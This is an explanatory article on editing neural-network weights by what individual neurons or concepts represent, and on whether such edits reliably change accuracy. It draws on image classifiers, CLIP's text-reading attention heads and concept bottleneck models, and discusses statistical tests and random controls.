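# Editing a model's parameters by what its neurons mean, and whether this reliably changes task accuracy

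## What a neuron, a label and an edit are

Neuron editing changes how a trained neural network behaves by altering the stored weights of individual units, which the editor picks for what they seem to represent. Suppose an image classifier calls huskies wolves whenever there is snow in the picture. Snow is then a spurious cue, a property that predicts the answer in the training data but not in general. An engineer who finds a unit that is active on snow can switch it off permanently, with no retraining. Neuron editing combines interpretability, which tries to explain what the parts of a network compute, with model editing, which tries to correct a trained network without retraining it. Experiments are needed to tell whether an edit raises accuracy, by how much, and whether it harms the network's other behaviour.

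### The neuron

A multilayer perceptron is a block of two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. Transformer language models have one in every layer, usually under the name feed-forward layer, and these blocks hold about two thirds of the model's parameters. A neuron is one hidden unit of such a block. It has input weights k, which decide when it is active, and an output vector u, which it adds to what later layers receive. For an input x the computation runs in two steps:

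a = f(k · x)

layer output = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + b

Here a is the neuron's activation, b is a constant bias vector, and f is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each neuron contributes a·u, a fixed vector multiplied by a number that varies with the input. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call k the key and u the value in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, because the layer works much like a lookup table. The keys match patterns in the text, and the layer returns the values. In a convolutional image classifier, the nearest equivalent of a neuron is a channel, which applies the same input weights at every position of the image.

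Many recent models use gated neurons. Farazi, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Kolpona*, write such a neuron's contribution as u · silu(g·x) · (p·x), where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The weights g act as a trigger, and once it fires, the weights p measure something about the input x. When silu(g·x) · (p·x) is negative, the neuron adds a vector pointing away from u. One neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has its most negative activations on text about Portland and Puget Sound and its most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

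A neuron seldom determines an output alone. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical piece of text activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every neuron in it.

### Where labels come from

A label is a short description of what a neuron responds to or promotes. Most labels start from top-activating examples. Someone runs many inputs through the network, sorts them by the neuron's activation a, and looks for what the highest ones share. Geva and colleagues had graduate students do this for 160 neurons. The students read the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most and wrote down every pattern that appeared in at least three of them. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly shallow,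 such as text ending in "substitutes", and in the higher layers they were more often topics, such as TV shows. Only one student read each neuron's examples, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have written the same label.

With a suitable dataset, a program can match neurons to concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, used images in which people had outlined every object, and looked for the concept whose outlines best overlapped the regions where a neuron was strongly active. Their score divides the area shared by the neuron and the concept by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. The best single-concept labels averaged 0.059. Logical combinations of up to ten concepts raised the average to 0.099, still a loose fit. Adding concepts could also change a label's meaning. For example, a unit first labeled "bullring" turned out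 to detect sports fields in general, except football fields.

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used language models to label all 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. An explainer model proposed 25 descriptions from the examples that activated a neuron most strongly. A second model, the simulator, used each description alone to predict the neuron's activations on text not shown to the explainer, and the method kept the description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations. The chosen descriptions had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. However, the scoring set for each neuron contained its 20 strongest examples and only five random ones, so a high score mostly reflects how well a description fits the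 top of the activation range.

All of these methods label a neuron by its input. One can also label it by its output, by multiplying u with the matrix that turns the model's final state into word scores and taking the highest-scoring words. Geva and colleagues checked whether the top word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They suggest that vectors in the lower layers may not yet be in a format compatible with the output matrix.

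Input and output labels can differ for the same unit. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) show a unit that is active on sentences about business competition and promotes the concept of war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war". They tested whether each description predicts what activates the unit (the input test) and whether it matches the text the model writes when they force the unit's activation up (the output test). For feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labels from top examples passed the input test 85.6% of the time and labels from the output projection passed 71.2% of the time. Labels from the output projection did better on the output test. This difference matters to anyone who edits by label, because an edit acts through the neuron's output.

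Another method finds neurons without describing them in words. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) raised each neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and added up how much the probability of the correct answer, such as "Dublin" for the capital of Ireland, depended on it at each step. This method, called attribution, finds neurons that matter for a prediction. But as Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) point out in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, it does not reveal which concept a neuron has learned. Labels from top examples have the opposite weakness, since a neuron can match a concept very well but hardly influence the answer.

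### Several meanings in one neuron

A single neuron often responds to unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons of an image classifier by hand and judged 31% of them polysemantic.

A label based on the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can be accurate and still leave out most of what the neuron does. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) describes a channel in the image classifier ResNet-50 whose highest activations come from snow and skiing scenes and whose lower activations come from dog-like animals. An editor who labels it "snow" and removes it also changes what the classifier computes for dogs. Oikarinen and Weng switched off every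 channel in turn and recorded the effect on each image. On average, the 15 images that activated a channel most accounted for 0.26% of its total effect, and the top tenth of all images accounted for 31%.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a false signal, called interference, of about 0.31 on each neighbour. On the two far directions the signal is about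 −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. The arrangement works because rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other. But switching off either dimension weakens the signal of at least four of the five features.

Lack of room may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) reports a mathematical result that random starting weights can produce them even in a network with more neurons than features, so widening a network isn't guaranteed to remove them. Some researchers therefore label the features that a sparse autoencoder finds, which are directions usually spread over many neurons. Others build in a concept layer, whose units stand for named concepts from the start.

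### What an editor can change

A parameter edit is a lasting change to stored weights. Retraining also changes weights, but an optimizer computes the new values from data. An activation intervention overrides an activation while the model runs, without changing the weights.

| Edit | Change to the weights | What the neuron adds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | u becomes 0 | nothing |
| Scaling | u becomes c·u | c·a·u |
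| Rewriting the output vector | u becomes u′ | a·u′, on the same inputs as before |
| Rewriting the whole neuron | input weights and u both change | a′·u′, possibly on quite different inputs |
| Changing a class weight | the weight w from the unit to one class becomes w′ | a·w′ to that class, the same as before to the others |

Dai and colleagues used two of these edits on the language model BERT. To erase a type of fact, such as people's places of birth, they set the output vectors u of 20 neurons to zero. To replace one fact, they took about four neurons, subtracted the vector of the old answer from each u and added eight times the vector of the new one. Changing only u is a fairly contained edit, because the neuron stays active on exactly the same inputs as before.

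Farazi and colleagues replace entire neurons, including their triggers. In the smaller of their two models, they overwrite existing neurons that have low average activation, so every before-and-after comparison there measures the combined effect of losing the old neuron and adding the new one. Their work belongs to weight-space programming, in which a language model inspects another model's weights and activations and edits those weights without gradient training.

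The class-weight edit applies when a unit feeds directly into the final classifier. Mu and Andreas found such a unit in a model that classifies whether a second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The unit is active mainly when the first sentence contains the word "man" and the second does not. Its weights are 0.040 for contradiction and −0.046 for entailment. On a pair about a guy pointing at a giant blackberry and a woman tearing down a giant display, its activation was 29.31, so it added about 1.17 to the score for contradiction and subtracted about 1.35 from the score for entailment. Setting only the contradiction weight to zero would remove the first effect, whereas zeroing the unit would remove both. Contradiction is the right answer for this pair, so either edit would weaken a correct prediction, even if removing this crude gender rule fixed errors on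 other pairs.

Researchers often test a neuron by ablation, which means holding its activation at zero or at its average value while the model runs. Holding it at zero on every input has the same effect as zeroing u, because the neuron's contribution is the product a·u, which is zero if either factor is. The other terms in the layer's sum don't change, so every later layer receives the same numbers in both cases. An experiment that clamps a neuron at zero throughout a test is therefore also evidence about the effect of zeroing u.

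The equivalence fails if the experimenter clamps the neuron only on selected inputs, because zeroing u affects every input. Clamping at the average ā corresponds to adding ā·u to the layer's bias and then zeroing u. Zeroing the neuron's input weights is not always equivalent to zeroing u. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an equation with biases, in which a neuron with zeroed input weights would keep whatever constant activation its own bias produces. Scaling u cannot reproduce an intervention that forces a silent neuron to be active, because a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing to the layer's output, however large u is.

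### One neuron and one prediction

Suppose a classifier chooses between classes A and B, and a neuron in its last hidden layer with activation a adds 0.6a to A's score and −0.1a to B's. On an input where a = 2.0, the neuron adds 1.2 to A's score and subtracts 0.2 from B's, which raises A's lead over B by 1.4. If A leads by 1.0, removing the neuron changes the lead to 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4, and the prediction flips to B. If A leads by 3.0, the same edit reduces the lead to 1.6 and the prediction stays the same. Whether an edit changes the prediction depends on the margin from all the other neurons, which the neuron's label does not describe.

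*Mind the Gaps* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) computes a language-model neuron's direct contribution to one word's lead over another as a(c·u)/s. Here a is the neuron's activation, u is its vector of output weights, c is the difference between the two words' output directions, and s is the scale by which the model divides its final state. Changing u also changes s slightly, so the formula is accurate only for small edits. A neuron in an early layer also has indirect effects, because later layers use its output.

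### Judging a change in accuracy

Target accuracy is accuracy on the task that the editor wants to change, and a side effect is any other change in behaviour. An edit that flips predictions will usually flip some in each direction, so the change in accuracy is a balance:

net change = (items rescued − items broken) / all items

Farazi and colleagues express the same change in accuracy as the share of items whose output changes, multiplied by the difference between the fraction of those items that go from wrong to right and the fraction that go from right to wrong. So if an edit alters the output on 3% of items, accuracy can move by at most 3 percentage points, however accurate the neuron's label is.

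Two edits can raise accuracy by the same amount while changing different numbers of answers. Suppose one edit corrects 60 of 1,000 items and breaks 40, while another corrects 20 and breaks none. Both gain 2.0 percentage points. Judging them requires a paired comparison, which runs the edited and unedited models on the same items and keeps only those that exactly one of them gets right. If the edit made no difference to accuracy, each of these items would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed. For 60 against 40, the two-sided probability, p, is about 0.057, so chance could plausibly explain the gain. For 20 against none, p is 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about 0.000002.

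Comparing only the two accuracy figures discards this information. For two independent samples of 1,000 items at around 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points, so a gain of 2.0 points would look like noise in both cases. The test is also useful for small samples. On a set of Python problems, Farazi and colleagues' edited model gained 16 correct answers and lost 5, which gives p = 0.027.

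A small p makes luck on those items an unlikely explanation, but it is not evidence that the label had anything to do with the result. Perhaps any disturbance of that size would have helped, for instance by reducing a bias towards answering "yes". A matched random control tests this by applying the same kind and size of edit to randomly chosen neurons, or in a random direction. When Dai and colleagues ran their fact-replacing edit, the new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases with the chosen neurons and in 0.0% with an equal number of random ones, so disturbance alone cannot explain their success. The match could have been closer, though. They equalised the number of neurons and the vectors added, but a random neuron may be barely active on the prompts in question, in which case it passes on little of any new output vector. A stricter control also matches the layer and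 the typical activation, and repeats the random draw. Beating one random set means little. Even with 19 random sets, the chosen neurons would beat them all one time in 20 if the label were irrelevant.

Picking the best of many edits can introduce a different error, selection bias. An editor who tries 20 useless edits on the same items has up to a 64% chance of finding at least one with p below 0.05, if the tests are independent. Testing the chosen edit on new items, not used to find the neuron or choose the edit, avoids this bias. Farazi and colleagues screen their edits on practice tasks that they did not use to build those edits.

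The source of the fresh items also matters. If snow accompanies wolves in the test pictures as it did in the training pictures, removing the snow neuron can lower measured accuracy even when the edit works as intended. The benefit would appear only on pictures that contain only one of the two.

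## Switching off described neurons in image classifiers

Image classifiers suit experiments on neuron removal because a program can check a neuron's label against the objects in the picture, and the accuracy on each class shows which classes the removal harms. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers found the neurons whose removal most reduced accuracy on a class, then read their labels. In another, published in 2022, researchers started from the labels and removed neurons to correct a fault. In both experiments, a neuron is a channel of a convolutional network, which the researchers call a unit.

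### How network dissection labels a unit

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedroom, airfield and ski resort. They labelled its units by network dissection, which compares the places where a unit is active with the places where a concept appears:

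1. Run held-out images through the network and enlarge each unit's activation map to the size of the image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 1% of all positions in all images, and mark the positions above it.
3. Use a separate segmentation model to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears. The concepts are objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
4. Score the unit against every concept and keep the best match as its label.

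The score is the one that Mu and Andreas used, shared area divided by total area, and is known as intersection over union (IoU).

Counting matches with an IoU of at least 0.04, Bau and colleagues found that the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although none of the 365 training classes is "airplane". On ImageNet, a collection of object photographs not used to train the network, they could distinguish airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy by applying a threshold to this unit's activation.

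An IoU of 0.09 is low for such a good detector. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the method's 2017 version for low scores, since even the best example units reached only 0.30. Scores are low partly because a unit is, by construction, active at only 1% of positions. If a concept covers 10% of positions, a unit that never fires outside it still scores only 0.01/0.10 = 0.10. The paper's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that overlap does not show whether the network uses the unit for anything to do with the concept. Finding that out requires removing the unit.

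### The units behind one scene class

Bau and colleagues removed units by setting their output to zero on every image, which is equivalent to zeroing their outgoing weights. They did not retrain the network. For each scene class, they ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one alone reduced accuracy on that class. To avoid selection bias, they ranked the units on training images and measured the effect of removing groups of them on held-out images.

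The four most important units for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Accuracy on a single class here means accuracy at distinguishing that class from all the others on a balanced test, so a network that never answers "ski resort" scores 50%.

| Units removed, out of 512 | Ski-resort accuracy (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 81.4% | 53.3% |
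| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Twenty units therefore account for nearly all of the network's ability to recognise ski resorts, and the other 492 contribute 3.7 points of accuracy. When Bau and colleagues repeated the experiment for each of the 365 classes, removing the class's top 20 units left an average accuracy of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

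The small drop in overall accuracy, from 53.3% to 52.6%, is larger than the loss of one class can explain. The validation set has 36,500 images, 100 per class, so a drop of 0.7 points is about 255 images. Ski resorts can account for at most 100 of these, so there must be a net loss of some 150 in other scenes. That is less than half a percent of the images of those scenes, so the edit was fairly precise, though more correct answers were lost outside the target class than inside it.

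Bau and colleagues chose units by how much damage their removal caused and read the labels afterwards. Their result is good evidence that important units tend to have sensible labels, but weaker evidence that a unit with a sensible label is important, which is what an editor who works from labels needs to know. Several units can share a label, as with "airplane" and "head" in this layer, and an editor who searches for "snow" might pick one that hardly affects the answer.

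In the same paper they did choose units by label, but in an image generator. They took a network trained to generate photographs of churches, ranked the units of one layer by their overlap with trees, and removed the top 20. Across 10,000 generated images, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The buildings remained, and the generator filled in walls and windows where trees had been. The labels therefore predicted the direction of the change, although nearly half of the tree area remained. Forcing 20 "door" units to be active added doors to buildings but hardly ever to trees or sky, so the effect depended on the surrounding part of the image.

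### Does selectivity predict the damage?

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had cast doubt on whether units with a clear meaning matter much at all. They measured how strongly each unit singles out one class:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere scores 0.8. They then held each unit's activation at zero and recorded how much the network's test loss changed. Loss measures error, taking into account how much probability the network gave to the right answer.

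In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from switching it off was 0.095, close to zero. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a 50-layer ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues warned that explanations based on highly selective units may mislead. They also acknowledged that their evidence was limited because they had measured selectivity for classes and not for features such as snow or wheels.

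Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, ran a similar experiment but looked at each class separately. They set a unit's weights and bias to zero, a parameter edit in the strict sense. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network that they trained on the 365 scene classes, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point. Removing a unit that is active on beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

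These findings are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues. Every class has the same number of test images, so overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, and a 23-point loss in one of 365 classes lowers it by 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that switching off more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it did more damage to the class each unit affected most.

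Chance inflates the accuracy loss measured for the worst-hit of 365 classes. With 200 test images per class, some class will probably lose a few points whichever unit is removed. To allow for this, Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer's activations, zeroed one coordinate, and rotated back, which removes a random direction instead of a unit. Removing random directions hurt the worst-hit class less than removing units did. The group removals also suggest that the losses are not just chance. Removing the five units whose removal most hurt a class lowered its accuracy by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing randomly chosen units made a negligible difference.

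An editor needs to know in advance which class will lose the most accuracy when a unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from the unit's overlap with 1,198 visual concepts. They trained it on three copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. It was right for 38.67% of the units, compared with 0.27% for picking one of the 365 classes at random, so what a unit detects is informative about what its removal will damage. But the prediction was wrong for most units, and the classifier used all 1,198 overlap scores, whereas a label keeps only the best-matching concept.

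Removing one unit at a time can also understate what each unit does. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that removing either of two units that carry the same information changes little, which may be why studies that removed many units in succession did find selectivity mildly useful. When Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet with dropout, silencing a random half of the units in its last convolutional layer at each training step, the network spread its information about each class over more units. Removing any one of them then did much less damage, and fewer units matched a concept.

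*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment in which Leavitt and Morcos penalised class selectivity during training to make a network's units less selective. Networks did not need selective units to classify well, and in some cases learning selectivity impaired them. This finding has little bearing on edits to a finished network, which may or may not use the unit being edited.

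### A correlation between clear labels and accuracy

Mu and Andreas tested whether a model is more accurate when its easily described neurons are active. Without switching any neurons off, they measured the whole model's accuracy on the inputs that activated each neuron, and compared this with how well the best description fitted that neuron. In an image classifier trained on the 365 scenes, the correlation was r = 0.31, so the model tended to be more accurate when well-described neurons were active. In their language-inference model, which judges pairs of sentences, the correlation was negative (r = −0.60).

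They attribute the reversal to the concepts available for describing neurons. For images, the descriptions used objects and parts that people had outlined because they help to identify a scene. For sentence pairs, the descriptions could use only individual words, parts of speech and the amount of shared vocabulary. A neuron that fits such a description well is probably using a shortcut, like the unit that reacts to "man" in only one of the two sentences.

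Neither correlation measures the effect of an edit. Bedrooms might be easy to classify and also full of neatly outlined beds. A bed neuron would then have a clear label and high accuracy on the images that activate it, even if the classifier ignored it. The relationship is also modest, since an r of 0.31 means that the fit of the description accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between neurons. The language result suggests that a neuron with a very clear label may be a candidate for removal, but testing this requires removing the neuron.

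### Removing neurons described as text detectors

Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, carried out that kind of test on images. Their labelling method, MILAN, writes a free description of each neuron instead of choosing from a fixed list. It takes the 15 images that activate the neuron most, masks everything except the active regions, and searches for the description d that maximises

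log p(d | regions) − 0.2 · log p(d)

The first term rewards descriptions that a person would plausibly give of those regions, and the second penalises descriptions that would suit almost any neuron. Both probabilities come from models trained on 60,000 human descriptions of 20,000 units. MILAN's descriptions agree with human ones better than network dissection's labels do, but some are plainly wrong, such as "noodle dishes" for a unit that people described as responding to animals, food and instruments. MILAN also left cupcakes out of its description of a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

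Hernandez and colleagues tested whether the wording of a neuron's description predicts the neuron's importance. They removed neurons from ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, 2% at a time, in an order set by a property of the descriptions, and compared the results with five random orders. Accuracy fell faster than under random removal when they started with neurons whose descriptions contain many adjectives, and more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combine very different words. The random baseline is appropriate, but it doesn't control for layer. Adjective neurons are most common in early layers, where Morcos and colleagues found that removals generally do more damage, so the neurons' position could explain part of the effect.

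The editing experiment used a dataset with a deliberate spurious cue. It had ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 training images each, and half of the training images had the correct class name printed in the top-left corner. The test set had 100 images per class, each printed with a random and therefore usually wrong class name. A new ResNet18 trained on this data reached 69.9% accuracy on ordinary test images and 58.8% on the misleading ones, so the printed words lowered its accuracy by 11.1 points.

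Of the 1,024 units examined, 300 had MILAN descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". Hernandez and colleagues removed each of these 300 units alone, measured the effect on validation accuracy, and then removed them cumulatively, starting with those that had the least effect.

| Neurons removed | How they set the number | Accuracy on misleading images |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 58.8% |
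| 8 text neurons | last point before validation accuracy falls for good | 61.9% |
| 13 text neurons | from accuracy on the misleading test images | 63.7% |
| neurons of any description, sorted the same way | – | gain of less than 1 point |

The better result closes 44% of the gap, but it requires access to the misleading test images. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that an engineer would not have these images in practice. The gain of 3.1 points from eight neurons, or 28% of the gap, is the fairer estimate of what the method can do.

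Neither gain is likely to be due to chance in the test items. With 1,000 test images, a gain of 4.9 points is a net gain of 49 correct answers. A paired comparison would give p below 0.05 unless the edit changed more than about 620 answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, which is implausible for the removal of 13 neurons. For the gain of 31 answers, the limit is about 250. These figures treat the choice of the 13 neurons as fixed, and they come from a single trained network, so they don't show how much the gain would vary with another random start.

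The comparison group is weaker than a matched random control. Hernandez and colleagues sorted all neurons by the same procedure and removed the least important ones, which rules out the sorting as the cause of the gain. But the least important of 1,024 neurons may do almost nothing, and they probably do somewhat less than the least important of 300 text neurons. A closer control would have removed, from the same layers, 13 neurons with other labels but similar individual effects.

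The sorting may also have limited the gain. The validation images came from the same source as the training images, so half of them had the correct class name in the corner. Removing a neuron that helps the network read those names lowers validation accuracy, so the sorting places that neuron late in the removal order. The procedure was thus likely to spare the text neurons that the shortcut depended on most. Sorting on images without printed words would avoid this problem.

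Side effects are the least certain part of the result, because Hernandez and colleagues do not report accuracy on ordinary, text-free images after the edit. Validation accuracy had already begun its final decline by the time they had removed 13 neurons. But reading the text in the validation images helps to classify them, so a successful edit would also lower accuracy somewhat.

### Text-reading components in CLIP

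Later researchers returned to the problem of misleading text in images, this time in CLIP, a family of models that place images and sentences in a shared space. CLIP classifies an image by finding the class name closest to it, and writing "iPod" on an apple can make it classify the apple as an iPod. Researchers experimented mostly on CLIP's attention heads instead of its neurons. Attention heads are parts of a transformer that move information between positions, here from patches of the image to the class token, the position whose final state represents the whole image.

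In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) give a reason for this choice. They trained simple classifiers to read the printed word from the class token at each layer. The attention layers made the word easier to read, while the feed-forward layers, which contain the neurons, tended to make it harder. They then measured what share of each attention head's attention to the image fell on patches with printed text. Starting with the highest share, they switched off each head if doing so improved accuracy on misleading images, and stopped once accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by 1 point.

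This raised accuracy by up to 22.06 points on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words, and lowered it by less than 1 point on the ordinary version. The selected heads made up at most 10.1% of the total. Accuracy also improved on other datasets of misleading text, including real photographs, so the selection was not specific to the images used to make it. On ordinary datasets, nearly all changes were within 1 point, and the largest loss was 1.74 points, on a test of aircraft types. Hufe and colleagues also found that moving more attention from the image patches to the class token in these heads progressively weakened the effect of the misleading words, while moving attention the other way strengthened it. This graded response is better causal evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

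Hufe and colleagues used accuracy on misleading images to decide which heads to keep. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, selected heads purely by what they respond to. They trained a sparse dictionary that splits each head's output into separate features and looked at the images that activate each one. Object features are active on images that look alike, such as Siamese cats, while text features are active on images that share only similar printed words. The researchers scored each feature on this difference and on how much of its activation came from patches containing text. Suppressing the heads that stood out on these scores improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four test sets, and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by up to 1%.

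To reduce the loss further, Liu and colleagues suppress a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. A fixed change to the weights could not do this unless a similar condition were added to the network. Liu and colleagues and Hufe and colleagues both edit activations rather than weights. Hufe and colleagues cancel a head's contribution to the class token but keep its contributions to the image patches, whereas zeroing the head's weights would remove both.

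The work on CLIP supports the main idea of the MILAN experiment. It reports larger gains and directly measures the harm to performance on ordinary images, but it removes a different component. Someone who looked only for text neurons in CLIP's feed-forward layers would probably miss much of the mechanism.

### Neurons and features in newer image models

Experiments on vision transformers, the architecture that CLIP's larger models use, confirm that how strongly a neuron responds is a poor guide to its importance. *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) compares ways of choosing neurons to remove. In four comparisons, removing neurons picked by their activation changed accuracy by between +0.16 and −2.80 points, while removing neurons picked for their joint influence on the output lowered it by between 2.40 and 26.50 points. In *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025),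 removing the connected groups of neurons that the method associates with a concept lowered accuracy by 33.85 points, while removing the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.81.

Recent checks on neuron labels often measure only what activates a neuron. *LINE* (2026), a labelling method, tests its descriptions by editing the picture. When an image-editing model removes the volcano from a photograph, the activation of the "volcano" neuron drops almost to zero. This is good evidence that the neuron detects volcanoes, but it does not show how well the classifier would perform without the neuron.

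In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) permanently edited the weights of a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of single neurons. Each edit multiplies a weight in the final layer by max(0, 1 − α|c|), where c is how strongly the feature involves the activation that the weight is applied to, and α sets the strength of the edit. On a test set of ten ImageNet classes, suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other nine classes.

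The effect of suppressing a feature shared between classes was less predictable. Flovik found a feature active on tower-like shapes in pictures of churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps but hardly changed accuracy on churches, even though one would expect a drop there from the label "tower". Flovik suggests that the network can also recognise a church by its steeple or stained glass, but relies on the tower feature for some older, column-shaped pumps. Suppressing the feature also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which are unrelated to towers.

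## People editing the named-concept layer of an image classifier

Flovik could label the tower feature only after training. Another approach gives the classifier a layer of named concepts from the start and lets people edit the weights between those concepts and the classes. Each weight has a stated meaning, such as how much "dog" counts towards "table". An editor can find a suspicious weight by reading a list and set it to zero without changing any other weight.

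### How a concept layer works

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues described the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). A network first turns the image into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The concept layer converts the embedding into one score per concept, and a linear classifier computes each class score from these:

class score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + bias

Here s₁ might be the score for "dog" and w₁ the weight from "dog" to the class. The original version needs training images that people have annotated for every concept.

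Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add the layer to an already-trained network. For each concept, they take 50 images that show it and 50 that don't, and find the flat boundary that best separates the two groups of embeddings. The direction perpendicular to that boundary is the concept's vector c. The concept's score for a new image is (embedding · c) / |c|². If the network is CLIP, its text encoder can produce c from the concept's name, without example images. They then train the linear classifier with a penalty on large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and keeps the list of concepts behind each class short enough to read.

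Adding the concept layer lowers accuracy somewhat. On CIFAR-10, the original CLIP network classified 88.8% of images correctly, compared with 77.7% for a version with 170 concepts learned from images and 83.3% for one with 206 concepts taken from text. A hybrid version recovers most of the loss, reaching 87.4%, by adding a second classifier that takes the embedding directly as input. But this classifier's inputs aren't named concepts, so it can still use a spurious cue that an editor has removed from the concept layer.

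A weight has its stated meaning only to the extent that the concept score it multiplies measures that concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that concepts read out of a finished network are less accurate than those from a layer trained to predict them. In one comparison, the average correlation with the true concept values was 0.72 for the former and 0.84 for the latter. High task accuracy does not guarantee that the scores measure their concepts. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that with enough concepts, a linear classifier can approximate the original network's predictions even from random concept vectors.

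Concepts also overlap. If an editor removes "dog" from the class "table", the concepts "fur" and "animal" may still carry much of the same information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore warn that a concept's weight may differ from its causal effect on the prediction.

### Removing a shortcut that the editor already knows

Yuksekgonul and colleagues first tested edits where they knew the spurious cue in advance. They used MetaShift, a dataset for studying how changes in an object's context between training and testing affect a model. In one of their ten scenarios, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, but the test pictures of tables contained a cat. The classifier chose among five classes. The edit set its weight from "dog" to "table" to zero.

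This edit, called pruning, raised average accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%. The gain may be smaller, since the listed results for the ten scenarios average 67.7%. Accuracy rose in five scenarios, stayed the same in two and fell in three, and most of the net gain came from one scenario with cars.

A second version of the edit was much more effective. After pruning, it scaled up the class's remaining positive weights until the weights had the same total size as before. This raised average accuracy to 75.0%, with gains in eight scenarios and no losses. Fine-tuning on images from the test setting reached 85.9%, but it requires data that an editor may not have.

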